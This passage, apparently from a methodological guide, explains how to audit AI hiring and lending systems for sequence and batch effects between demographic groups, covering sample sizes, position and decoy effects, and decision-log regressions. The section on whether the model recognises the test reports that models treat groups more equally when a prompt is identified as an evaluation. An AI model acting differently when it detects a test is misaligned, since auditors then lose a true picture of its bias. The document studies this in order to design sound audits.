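The test also needs to vary the order of the groups within a history. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the ratings from two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, depended on whether a man or a woman came first, and that the size of this effect varied by profession. People's ratings did not depend on the order. If the system ranks applicants, the test also has to rotate their places in the list, because the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 of a position in the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected.

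The auditor should run all six histories over the same days and record the model version for each answer. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how language models judged start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model was still available under the same name a year later, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. An auditor who ran the neutral histories before such a change and the fair ones after it could mistake the change for a sequence effect.

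The earlier verdicts can come from a script or from the model. A script gives the auditor exact control and is usually the only way to produce a biased history, but the model may react differently to verdicts it would never have given. To use the model's own decisions, the auditor supplies the earlier files and lets the model judge them. If the files' merits are clear, the model will usually produce the intended fair history. When it doesn't, the auditor should keep the run and count it under the files she assigned, because dropping such runs could make the remaining ones less comparable with runs that followed other histories.

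The test should use histories of several lengths. Participants in moral credential experiments typically made only one or a few fair choices, fewer than in Temkit's shortest histories. Extending Temkit's histories beyond five items made no difference on average, but one model, Llama 3.2 3B, was 13 percentage points more likely to approve a piece of code after fifty mostly positive verdicts than after five. Histories of one, five and twenty decisions would cover much of this range.

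The position of the important decisions in the sequence may also matter. Human interviewers in Radbruch and Schiprowski's study reacted about three times as strongly to the previous candidate as to the average other candidate. For the two language models that Temkit tested for this, five mostly negative verdicts had about the same effect whether they came at the start of a fifty-item history, came at the end or were spread throughout it.

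Finally, half the prompts can ask whether to accept the applicant and half whether to reject. A model that just repeats the word "yes" will accept people under one wording and reject them under the other. Temkit tried this with two models and got different results, but 21 items were too few to show whether the difference was real.

### How many decisions the test needs

*D* is harder to measure than a single gap because it combines the random errors of four selection rates instead of two. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives standard errors of 2σ/√*N* for one gap and 4σ/√*N* for the difference between two gaps, with *N* decisions split evenly between the conditions. Here σ is the standard deviation of a single decision, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when the selection rate *p* is 50%.

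For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.802 standard errors in size. That is 1.960 for the significance level plus 0.842 for the 80% chance. An effect of size *d* therefore requires:

One gap: *N* = (2.802 × 2σ / *d*)²

Difference between two gaps: *N* = (2.802 × 4σ / *d*)²

For an effect of 5 points, *d* is 0.05. Testing for an isolated gap then takes 56.04², or about 3,140 decisions, and testing for a difference between two gaps takes 112.08², or about 12,560. The larger total covers two histories, with 3,140 decisions for each group after each history. Testing six histories with the same number of decisions per group would take 37,680.

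An effect of 5 points may be too large a target. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, the significant race gaps in models from 2024 or later were between 0.4 and 3.0 points. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many decisions.

Matched copies can considerably reduce the number of decisions an auditor needs, because the copies in a pair usually get the same answer. If selection rates are near 50% and a share *q* of pairs get different answers, the auditor needs only 2*q* times as many decisions as the formulas give. For example, if 6% of pairs get different answers, the auditor needs 12% as many. The last column of the table applies that rate, assuming that each pair goes through both histories and that disagreements after one history are unrelated to those after the other.

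| Effect to detect | One gap, independent decisions | Difference between gaps, independent decisions | Difference between gaps, matched copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,140 | 12,560 | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 78,500 | 9,400 |
| 1 point | 78,500 | 314,000 | 37,700 |

Pairing helps much less with borderline files. If a model accepts a file at random half the time, its decisions on the two copies will differ half the time even without any bias, and pairing doesn't help at all. Borderline files may still be worth using because a history is likely to affect decisions on them more. Some suppliers reveal the probability the model gave each answer, and comparing those probabilities avoids the noise of a random choice between "yes" and "no".

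An auditor who plans a test to detect a single gap and then searches the same data for a sequence effect will probably miss it. Gelman calculates that a test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a change in that effect half as large. Estimates of the change that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times too large. Detecting a 2.5-point change in a gap as reliably as a 5-point gap requires sixteen times as many decisions, or about 50,000.

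### Allowing for repeated files and histories

These numbers hold only if every comparison is independent, but the test uses the same files many times. A history may affect some files more than others, and running the same file again doesn't show how the history would affect a different one. The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations per file and ρ is the share of their variation that comes from differences between files. Temkit had 8,387 observations from 63 items, or about 133 per item, and estimated ρ at 0.066. After this correction, its observations were equivalent to only about 870 independent ones.

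Suppose an auditor has 157 files and runs each one 20 times for each group after each of two histories. That makes 12,560 decisions, or 3,140 sets of four, each of which gives one estimate of *D*. With the same ρ as in Temkit's data, the correction is 2.25, so the test needs about 28,300 decisions. She would need more files to reach the required 3,140 independent sets, because the original 157 can't provide the equivalent of more than 157 / 0.066, or about 2,380, however many times she runs them.

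Histories need variety for the same reason. If thousands of files follow a single fair script, the test measures the effect of that script, including any odd phrase in it. La Cava and Tagarelli allowed for both kinds of repetition with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the histories and decisions at random from the data and recalculates the result. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. Rewording a history does not make it a new one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of most test questions but redrew each question together with all its paraphrases, because the answers to them were related. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

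Testing several histories, lengths and jobs also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran chose one main test in advance and corrected together for their 36 planned comparisons between groups, none of which was significant after the correction.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that detects a bias test may treat groups more equally than it would in real use. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a sentence identifying the prompt as an evaluation greatly reduced the models' bias on a task called Donation Bet.

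Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models recognised their audit by showing them earlier requests in a new session and asking what the requests were for. Some of these requests had asked for a ranking of four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models identified all of these as fairness tests when given multiple-choice answers, and 89% when answering in their own words. They had also ranked the four candidates equally every time, so the rankings could not reveal any preference. But the models also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal rankings don't show that they were hiding a bias.

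It is hard to measure whether a model recognizes a test. On the multiple-choice question, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the requests in which the four applications differed in quality, but also for 74% of similar requests that contained no comparison between groups. When they described the requests in their own words, they called only 2% and 5% of them fairness tests, respectively, so the multiple-choice options probably suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

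A sequence test could produce a false consistency pattern if the model recognizes the test more often after one history than another. If a fair history full of conspicuous names makes the test more obvious than the neutral history does, the model may become more careful, and the gap will narrow. The auditor can make the test less obvious by varying the quality and names of the earlier applicants. She can also ask the model, in a separate session and without suggesting answers, what each kind of history seemed to be for. If bias tests come up much more often in its answers about one history than another, a difference between their gaps may come from the model recognizing the test.

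### Checking that the test can find an effect

Before relying on the test, the auditor should check it in a case where the true effect is zero. Kaplan did this by comparing two samples of answers from the same model. In a sequence test, the auditor can split the neutral runs at random into two halves, pretend one half followed a fair history and calculate *D*. If she repeats this many times, about 5% of the results should be significant. A much higher share would mean her margin of error is too small.

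She also needs to know whether the test would detect a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their medical triage rankings and checked whether the analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The effects in dispute were about the same size as the smaller ones.

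A colleague could change a random 10% of group B's acceptances after the fair history into rejections. If group B's selection rate was 50%, this would increase *D* by 5 points. The person analysing the data should not know which disparity, if any, the colleague added.

Changing the recorded answers checks the analysis, but not whether the prompts can bring out an effect in a real system. To check the prompts, the auditor needs a system known to have an effect. She could create one by giving a copy of the system a hidden instruction to be stricter with group B after accepting one of its members, then see whether the test detects the effect.

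A sequence test should use the same reasoning setting as employers or lenders, or both settings if they can choose, because the setting can change the results. Kaplan trained models on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful. When one model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share grew. In the hiring audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, two models' ratings showed a small advantage for Black names that nearly disappeared with reasoning switched on, although this result was exploratory.

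### When the test finds nothing

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose 2,000 independent decisions give a *D* of 2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +11, so the system could have no sequence effect, a moderate consistency pattern or a licensing pattern of 10 points. If 20,000 decisions gave the same estimate, the interval would run from about −1 to +5. Neither result is significant, but only the larger test rules out a big effect.

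In an equivalence test, the auditor sets a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and concludes that any effect is smaller than the margin only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it, here between -5 and +5 points. A 90% interval corresponds to a 5% risk of error at each end. If the true effect is zero, the auditor needs about 13,700 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion, slightly more than for a test designed to detect a 5-point effect.

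Vohra and Ravikiran show how much sample size matters. They took their margins from a study of charitable aid, in which the largest penalty in rankings was 0.067 of a position. Their first sample of hiring rankings showed no significant penalty for Black names, but it could only rule out penalties above 0.174. After adding 12,000 placements, they still found no significant penalty and could rule out any above 0.052. They disclosed that they had decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 of a position, so the audit could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

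The choice of margin depends on the audit's purpose. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the priority is avoiding false accusations, from screening, where it is missing as few violations as possible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares an audit's starting assumption to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to overturn it to the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that a system has no sequence effect, a test with too few decisions will usually leave that presumption in place, which favours the operator. If she instead presumes an effect at least as large as the margin, the operator has to supply enough data to rule it out.

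## Testing batches and shortlists

Employers often decide on a batch of applicants together, in one prompt, ranking or hiring round. A controlled sequence test puts a chosen history before one applicant, but in a batch there is no before and after. The applicants also compete for the same places, so one person's result properly depends on who else applied. Suppose ten people apply for three interviews and the third-highest score is 82. If someone who scores 90 joins the batch, the applicant with 82 loses her place without being treated unfairly.

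An auditor has to separate this competition from influences unrelated to merit. She can do this by changing one feature of the batch at a time while keeping the qualifications the same.

| Procedure | What the auditor changes | Result in a sound system |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the batch | Only the order of the files | The same people get the places, apart from ties and random variation |
| Replace a candidate who should not matter | One applicant far below the cut-off, for another equally far below it | Nobody else's chance changes |
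| Change the group mix | The names and other group signals on the competing files | The test applicant's chance stays the same, whichever group she belongs to |

As in the replay test, she also needs to run one unchanged batch many times. If the employer has a rule that balances the shortlist by group, changing the mix should have only the effect expected from that rule.

### Reordering the same files

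An auditor can try all 24 possible orders of four files, but ten files have more than 3.6 million. Rotating ten files takes only ten runs. Between runs, everyone moves down one place and the last file goes to the top, so each applicant appears in each position once. However, each applicant still follows the same neighbour in nearly every run, so one who looks weak after a very strong applicant will look weak nearly every time. Adding some random orders solves this by changing who follows whom.

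The auditor should shuffle the labels too. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, note that a model may prefer the letter A to B whatever the letters stand for. If the first file is always candidate A, the auditor can't tell a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb compared several ways of asking a model to judge the same résumés. They wrote a basic résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, then made stronger and weaker versions by adding preferred qualifications or removing required ones, for 210 in all. Four open-weight models judged them one at a time, in pairs and in lists of four.

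Scoring résumés from 0 to 100 was the best way to detect differences in qualifications. When a résumé lost three required qualifications, its average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model. When the models could only answer "shortlist" or "reject", the share of shortlist answers fell in 12 jobs for one model and in just 2 for another. Scoring each résumé alone also avoids effects from its position in a list. But the models used the scale differently, and the cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73.

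When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but some of the other answers may have been ties, which the models could also declare.

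The lists of four showed the same tendency. The strongest résumé was the most likely to be picked overall, but it did best in last place and worse the closer it was to the top. A sound system should pick the same résumé in every order, whether or not the "stronger" résumés really were stronger. The human experts who checked them agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements.

Other models favour the top of the list. Those in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit did so slightly. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which one suitable résumé moved through a list of 15. ChatGLM3-6B, a small model without extra training, did well when that résumé came first and much worse when it came last. Training a model on lists, without measures to counter position effects, left it highly sensitive to position. An auditor therefore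 can't assume which end of the list a model favours, and has to measure the effect in the system the employer uses.

A position effect that ignores group membership can still produce a gap between groups. Suppose a system picks one person from each batch of two women and two men, all equally qualified, and the chances of being picked are 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% from the first position to the last. If the order is random, women get half the jobs. But if the employer lists people in the order they applied, and both women come first in 70% of batches and last in the other 30%, women get 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 65% = 44% of the jobs and men get 56%, for an impact ratio of 0.79.

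Grouping candidates in the list may also matter. *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* (Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli, 2023) describes an experiment by Feng and co-authors in which people chose more gender-diverse teams when candidates were grouped by gender than when the same candidates were listed in random order. An auditor could include grouped lists among the orders she tests. The audit by Roy and colleagues can't show whether position affects one group more than another, because it tested names only on résumés that the models judged one at a time.

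### Replacing a candidate who should not matter

Economists have a minimum standard for sound choices, called regularity. Adding an option to a set should never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. On a shortlist, a new applicant may displace someone but should not improve any existing applicant's chances.

Valkanova and Yordanov tested this standard on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. In one example, two nurses applied for a job that needed clinical decision-making and patient care equally. The first had three years' experience in decision-making and six in patient care, and the second had the reverse. The researchers then added a third nurse, with two years in decision-making and five in patient care. She had less experience than the first nurse in both skills, but more than the second in patient care. She should never get the job, and her presence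 is no evidence of which of the other two is better.

People faced with such a decoy tend to move towards the option that clearly beats it, which psychologists call the attraction effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same. The researchers tested six jobs and averaged over every order of the candidates to cancel out the effect of position. Adding the decoy made the candidate who beat it more likely to be chosen in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, but the effect appeared there too when the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it was meant to help. A warning that explained the effect and how to avoid it made no significant difference on average.

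With GPT-3.5, a decoy generally helped a stronger candidate of the same gender but did little for one of the other gender. In two of the six jobs, adding a weak man reduced the chances of the woman who was better than him. If most applicants are men, a strong man is more likely to be in a batch with a weaker man than a strong woman is to be in one with a weaker woman, so a preference for easy comparisons could look like a preference for men. Valkanova and Yordanov found no significant difference by gender for GPT-4.

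Decoys can get into a batch by accident, for example when an employer's database holds both an old and a current CV for one person. An applicant could also submit a worse CV under another name to help their real one.

Simple scoring software can fail the same test. Suppose it compares applicants by test score and years of experience, rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the two. Xavier has a test score of 80 and 4 years of experience, and Yusuf has a score of 70 and 8 years. A third applicant has a lower test score and less experience than either of them.

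| Third applicant | Xavier's total | Yusuf's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on the test, 3 years | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | Yusuf |
| 68 on the test, 0 years | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.17 + 1.0 = 1.17 | Xavier |

Replacing one hopeless applicant with another changes the winner, because it changes how much each point and each year are worth.

The auditor should replace an applicant instead of adding one, so that the list stays the same length and the other applicants keep their positions. She should choose the replacement using the employer's written criteria. Other applicants' results can be informative. For instance, low scores throughout a batch can suggest that a test was too hard. If the criteria allow for that, a weak applicant may legitimately affect how the system interprets the other applicants' scores.

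### Changing the group mix

To test how the mix of men and women in a batch affects decisions, the auditor keeps every qualification fixed and changes only the names. She puts a borderline file in a batch with nine others and makes two copies of the batch, one with a woman's name on the borderline file and one with a man's. She runs both copies with women's names on two of the other nine files, and again with women's names on seven. She should vary which of the other files get women's names from run to run, so that the women are no better or worse qualified than the men. The table gives invented results.

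| Women among the other nine | Man's copy selected | Woman's copy selected | Man's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 52% | −2 points |
| Seven | 51% | 41% | +10 points |

The calculation is the same as in a controlled sequence test, except that the mix of applicants replaces the history. The gap moves by 12 points against the woman when she competes with more women. The system may have a target number of women for the shortlist, or it may compare her mainly with the other women. To tell which, the auditor can give the extra women's names only to applications too weak to be shortlisted. Those women won't take any places, so a system with a target should treat the test applicant as it did when there were fewer women. A system that compares women with each other should now favour her.

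People choosing members of a group sometimes aim for a certain number of women. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity Thresholds*, studied US corporate boards and ran four experiments on how people add members to a group. In the experiments, people became abruptly less likely to add a woman once a board had two, the usual number at the time. A single appointment might therefore look like bias against women or a preference for them, depending on how many women were already on the board.

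In *Demographic "Stickiness"*, Chang and Kirgios found that people disproportionately chose a replacement from the same demographic group as the person who had left. They examined 2,163 appointments of US federal judges and 5,616 of company directors, and ran four experiments. If an employer's prompt names the previous holder of a job, the auditor should vary that name as well.

### Choosing one person or several

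The number of decisions a person makes at once can also change whom they choose. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments with 3,509 participants. In the first, people imagined hiring for a technology company with five vacancies. Some filled one vacancy and others filled all five on one screen. Each vacancy had three candidates, at least two of them men, and the women always had a middling amount of experience. People who filled one vacancy chose a woman 7.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for people who filled all five.

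The effect also appeared when the choices had real consequences.

| Task | Women chosen, one choice | Women chosen, several choices |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined technology jobs, first experiment | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Leader of a real business competition team | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Speakers for a real conference | 32.2% | 45.8% |

The competition produced the largest gap, perhaps because the only woman available was a candidate for team leader. People choosing the whole team could see that it would be all male if they passed her over.

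Chang and colleagues argue that people notice diversity more when they choose a group. When they told participants that the company strongly valued diversity, the gap almost vanished, with women chosen 36.5% of the time in single choices and 37.1% in sets. In a supplementary study where women were in the majority, people making single choices picked fewer men. In another, the researchers gave the single-choice group four unrelated decisions, such as choosing a couch, and found the effect again, so tiredness doesn't explain it.

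These results do not show a sequence effect, because each person in the single-choice groups made one hiring decision, with no earlier ones to influence it. *The isolated choice effect* (2022), which extends the work to race, comes closer to testing a sequence. In four of its eight experiments, participants in China made three choices, either all at once or one every three days. Two of every five candidates were Black. In the first of these experiments, participants hired Black candidates 45.1% of the time when choosing all at once and 31.0% when choosing every three days.

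Choosing people in sets did not always help Black people. Participants who were asked to dismiss employees chose Black employees 42.4% of the time when choosing in sets and 32.3% when choosing one at a time. They seem to have wanted variety even among the people they dismissed. The estimates need some caution because the paper's regressions give effects well above the raw differences, almost four times as large in one experiment.

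The effect may not extend to age. Jolles and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments with 4,096 participants. Choosing in sets increased the selection of older candidates in two of the experiments, but they found no effect overall. None of these experiments followed real employers over time.

Other research varies how many candidates people see for one job. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) had 554 students act as employers in a Harvard laboratory. Each could hire a person who had already done one round of a task, or take someone at random from the pool. The employers' pay depended on how well their hire did in the second round. They saw either one candidate or a man and a woman together, along with each candidate's sex and first-round score. The candidates had scored 9 or 10, and the average was 10.

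On an arithmetic task, 65% of employers who saw only the man, who scored 9, hired him, while 44% of those who saw only the woman, who scored 10, hired her. When employers saw the two together, 3% hired the man and 57% hired the woman. Across the arithmetic task and a word puzzle, about 51% of employers chose a below-average candidate when they saw one person, compared with about 8% when they saw two.

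Part of that drop is arithmetic, since employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two. The pairs also always had different scores, so nobody had to choose between an equally good man and woman. The experiment therefore shows that people relied more on performance when they could compare candidates, but not that they would have been fair if the candidates had performed equally well. No one appears to have directly replicated the study.

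Bohnet and colleagues varied how many candidates people compared. Chang and colleagues varied how many jobs people filled, and showed everyone three candidates for each job. An auditor of software should vary these two numbers separately. She can put the same files in requests of one, three or ten candidates, and ask the system to fill one job or several in each request. If the gap between groups changes, a test of single files won't measure the gap for an employer who submits files in batches.

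### Variation between batches

Balancing and other links between decisions can leave selection rates unchanged, but they alter how much the results vary from batch to batch. Suppose each batch has 10 group B applicants and the system selects each one independently half the time. The number selected averages 5, and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

*np*(1 − *p*) = 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5

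The auditor counts the group B applicants selected in each batch and calculates the variance of those counts. With 100 batches, the result would fall between about 1.9 and 3.2 by chance in 95% of tests. A much lower figure suggests that the system balances its decisions within each batch. If it selected 5 group B applicants in half the batches, 4 in a quarter and 6 in a quarter, the variance would be 0.5.

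A variance much higher than 2.5 suggests that selecting one group B applicant is associated with selecting others. If every pair of decisions has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes 2.5 × (1 + 9ρ). Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 4.75, because each batch contains many pairs.

Differences in applicant quality between batches can produce the same result without any link between decisions. Suppose half the batches arrive after a careers fair at a leading university, and each group B applicant in them has a 70% chance. In the other batches the chance is 30%. The system decides every case independently, so the variance within each kind of batch is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1. The averages for the two kinds are 7 and 3, each 2 away from the overall average of 5, which adds 2² = 4. The total variance is 6.1, more than twice the expected figure.

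Low variance can be just as misleading. If each batch has five excellent group B applicants and five poor ones, the number selected will hardly change from batch to batch. A fixed number of places also reduces the variance, because each selection leaves fewer places for everyone else.

| How the system selects from 10 group B applicants | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently, with a 50% chance | 5 | 2.5 |
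| Aims for five, and picks four, five or six | 5 | 0.5 |
| Five with a 90% chance and five with a 10% chance, independently | 5 | 0.9 |
| At random for 10 places, with 10 group A applicants competing | 5 | 1.3 |
| Decisions in a batch have a correlation of 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Independently, with a 70% chance in good batches and 30% in poor ones | 5 | 6.1 |

All six systems select half of group B, but 2.5 is the right benchmark only for the first.

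An auditor who builds her own batches can deal with part of the problem by assigning files to them at random, which stops good applicants from clustering. She can get a better benchmark by running every batch again with the group signals removed and counting how many of the same 10 people the system selects. File quality and the number of places are the same in both runs, so if group membership doesn't affect the selections, the variance of this count across batches should be about equal in both. With 100 batches in each run, chance would rarely make one variance more than one and a half times the other.

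If the variance is higher with the names than without, the system is treating group B applicants in a batch alike because of their group. If it is lower, the system is probably balancing. If both variances are well above 2.5 and about equal, the cause may be differences in applicant quality between batches or a standard that shifts from one batch to the next. Running one batch many times distinguishes between these causes, because its applicants stay the same.

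## Testing records of real decisions

An auditor often can't send test applications to a hiring or lending system, or copy and reset it, but she may still be able to get its log of decisions about real applicants. The log reflects conditions that are hard to reproduce in an experiment, such as the memory an agent has built up over a year and the staff who overrule the software. However, the auditor didn't choose which applicants and decisions came before each case. If group B applicants do badly just after the system has accepted another group B applicant, the acceptance may be the cause, or the next applicants may have been weaker.

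### What the log has to contain

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Decision time | To find busy periods, long pauses and changes of rule |
| Order actually processed | To know which decision came directly before each one |
| Session | To know where a history starts afresh, such as a new chat or vacancy |
| Model version | To keep decisions by different models apart |
| Qualifications, as the system received them | To check whether the applicants after an acceptance were weaker |
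| Group, or a proxy that the law allows | To measure the gap |
| Human overrides | To separate the software's recommendation from the final decision |

Tests should use the order in which the system processed applications, which can differ from the order in which they arrived. If one application waits an hour for a credit report, the system may decide thirty others in the meantime. Time stamps don't always show the processing order. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) had to leave out US asylum cases that shared a time stamp, because the records didn't show which one the judge had decided first. Software that handles many applications at once should log when it started and finished each decision, since only decisions that were already complete can have affected a new one.

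Recording overrides lets the auditor analyse the recommendations and the final decisions separately. If only the final decisions show a sequence effect, the human reviewers are the likely source.

### Measuring the change in the gap

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. For a sequence effect between groups, the auditor can use

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*B*ₜ + β₂*H*ₜ + β₃(*B*ₜ × *H*ₜ) + controls + error

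*Y* is 1 if the system accepts applicant *t* and 0 if it rejects her. *B* is 1 if she belongs to group B, and *H* is 1 if the system accepted the applicant before her. The controls include her qualifications and the time of day.

β₂ is the change in group A's selection rate after an acceptance. β₃, the interaction, is how much more or less group B's rate changes. It is the same quantity as *D* in a controlled test but with the opposite sign, so a negative β₃ means that the gap moves against group B.

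To test for licensing, the auditor should set *H* to 1 only if the accepted applicant came from group B. In the 1,000-applicant example, β₃ would then be −25 points. But this compares group B acceptances with everything else, including all decisions about group A. A cleaner test uses only decisions that directly follow a group B applicant, and compares those after an acceptance with those after a rejection. The accepted applicants were probably stronger, so the auditor should also control for the previous applicant's qualifications. Otherwise she could mistake a contrast with a strong predecessor for a reaction to the previous decision.

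β₃ would measure a causal effect if the histories were randomised. In a log of real decisions, it does so only if the previous decision is unrelated to how good the next applicant is, given the controls.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues used a regression like this one, without the group terms, to test whether people tend to reverse their last decision. Their largest set of legal records covers 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 US judges between 1985 and 2013. These records suit the test because each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges generally heard them in the order they were filed. The researchers also controlled for recent grants by other judges in the same court, in case a new conflict abroad had brought in a run of strong claims.

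| Asylum decisions included | Number | Change in the chance of a grant after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | −0.5 points |
| Leaving out judges who nearly always grant or nearly always deny such cases | 80,733 | −1.1 points |
| Also heard on the same day as the previous case | 36,389 | −1.6 points |
| Also the same type of case as the previous one | 23,990 | −3.3 points |

In the last row, "type" means whether the person applied voluntarily or as a defence against deportation. The estimate of 3.3 points, which the paper puts first, comes from less than a sixth of the decisions, and the estimate for all decisions is significant only at the 10% level. There are good reasons for each restriction. For example, a judge who denies almost everyone seldom switches between denying and granting. An auditor who plans to restrict the data in this way should still say so in advance. The researchers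 calculate that about 1.6% of decisions in the narrowest sample would have gone the other way without the effect.

The loan data come from an experiment in India by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper. They had 188 bank loan officers judge real past applications, six per session, in random order. When officers earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, they were 8.1 percentage points less likely to approve a loan just after approving one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the drop was 22.5 points. When pay depended on the accuracy of their decisions, the effect across all officers was close to zero.

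Most sessions contained four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one less likely to be good. That explains little of the result, because the drop was still 7.1 points when the researchers controlled for whether the current loan was good. The officers also don't seem to have worked out the pattern, since those with the most to gain from using it showed the least reversal.

The baseball dataset is much larger, with about 1.5 million ball-or-strike calls by umpires. Cameras recorded where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. As in Temkit's experiments on language models, history had the most influence on borderline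 cases.

Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is unlikely to continue even when each event is independent. They adapt the economist Matthew Rabin's model, in which people treat cases as if they were drawn from a small urn. If the urn holds ten cases and five are strong, drawing a strong one leaves four in nine, so the chance that the next is strong seems to fall from 50% to 44%. A judge who has just granted asylum therefore expects the next claim to be weaker, which can lead the judge to deny a close one. The researchers also tested other explanations.

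| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A quota, or learning where to set the bar | Does the latest decision matter when the number of recent approvals is the same? | Yes for judges and umpires; unclear for loan officers |
| Making up for a bad call | Do umpires reverse themselves more after a mistake? | No, they do so more after a correct call |
| Wanting to look fair to others | Does the effect appear when nobody else will see the order of decisions? | Yes, for loan officers |
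| Contrast with the previous case | Does the quality of the previous case matter beyond the decision on it? | Not reliably, but the measures of quality were imprecise |

Because of those imprecise measures, the researchers could not rule out contrast. Radbruch and Schiprowski's interview data make contrast a serious possibility in hiring.

### Why a reversal is not moral licensing

Reversing a decision after a run of similar ones is not in itself moral licensing. Asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant a case after two grants in a row than after two denials, but this difference doesn't show whether they had become freer to act on a prejudice. Umpires showed the same pattern, although calling a strike gives them no moral credential.

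Even a change in the gap may have another cause. When two asylum applicants in a row came from different countries, a grant to the first lowered the second's chance by 2.0 percentage points. When they came from the same country, a grant lowered the second's chance by 6.2 points. The same regression shows that applicants from the same country as the previous one did 3.4 points better than others after a denial and 0.9 points worse after a grant. These results fit the gambler's fallacy better than licensing, with judges expecting reversals mainly among cases that seem alike. Judges who felt licensed by a generous decision would have no reason to favour a person whose compatriot they had just turned down. An auditor who saw only the drops of 2.0 and 6.2 points would report a licensing pattern against whichever nationality had just succeeded.

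Chen and Nagarathinam looked at race more directly in a later analysis of asylum records, *The Relativity of Racial Perception*. They gave each nationality a skin-tone rating from 1 (lightest) to 8 (darkest). An applicant's chance of being granted asylum fell by 0.25 percentage points for each point their rating was darker than the previous applicant's. They interpret this as a contrast in how judges perceive skin colour. It isn't evidence of licensing, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the judge granted the previous case. Since everyone of the same nationality gets the same rating, the effect could also reflect something else about the previous applicant's country, such as how strong claims from there usually are.

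### Drift, proxies and repeated searching

Applicants rarely arrive in random order. A recruitment agency may send its best candidates together, or software may sort files by score before anyone judges them. Acceptances then follow acceptances, which looks as if the system is repeating its previous decision. To check for this, the auditor can run the same regression with the current applicant's qualifications as the outcome instead of the decision. If the previous decision predicts the qualifications, the order isn't random. Chen and colleagues ran this check for baseball and found that pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a true strike after a called strike. That would have made the umpires' tendency to reverse their previous call look weaker than it was.

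As another check, Chen and Nagarathinam replaced the previous applicant's skin-tone rating with a later applicant's, and the effect disappeared. This is the expected result, because a later applicant's skin tone should not affect a judge's current decision. An auditor can do the same with the next applicant's group or qualifications, but she shouldn't use the next decision, because a real sequence effect would link it to the current one.

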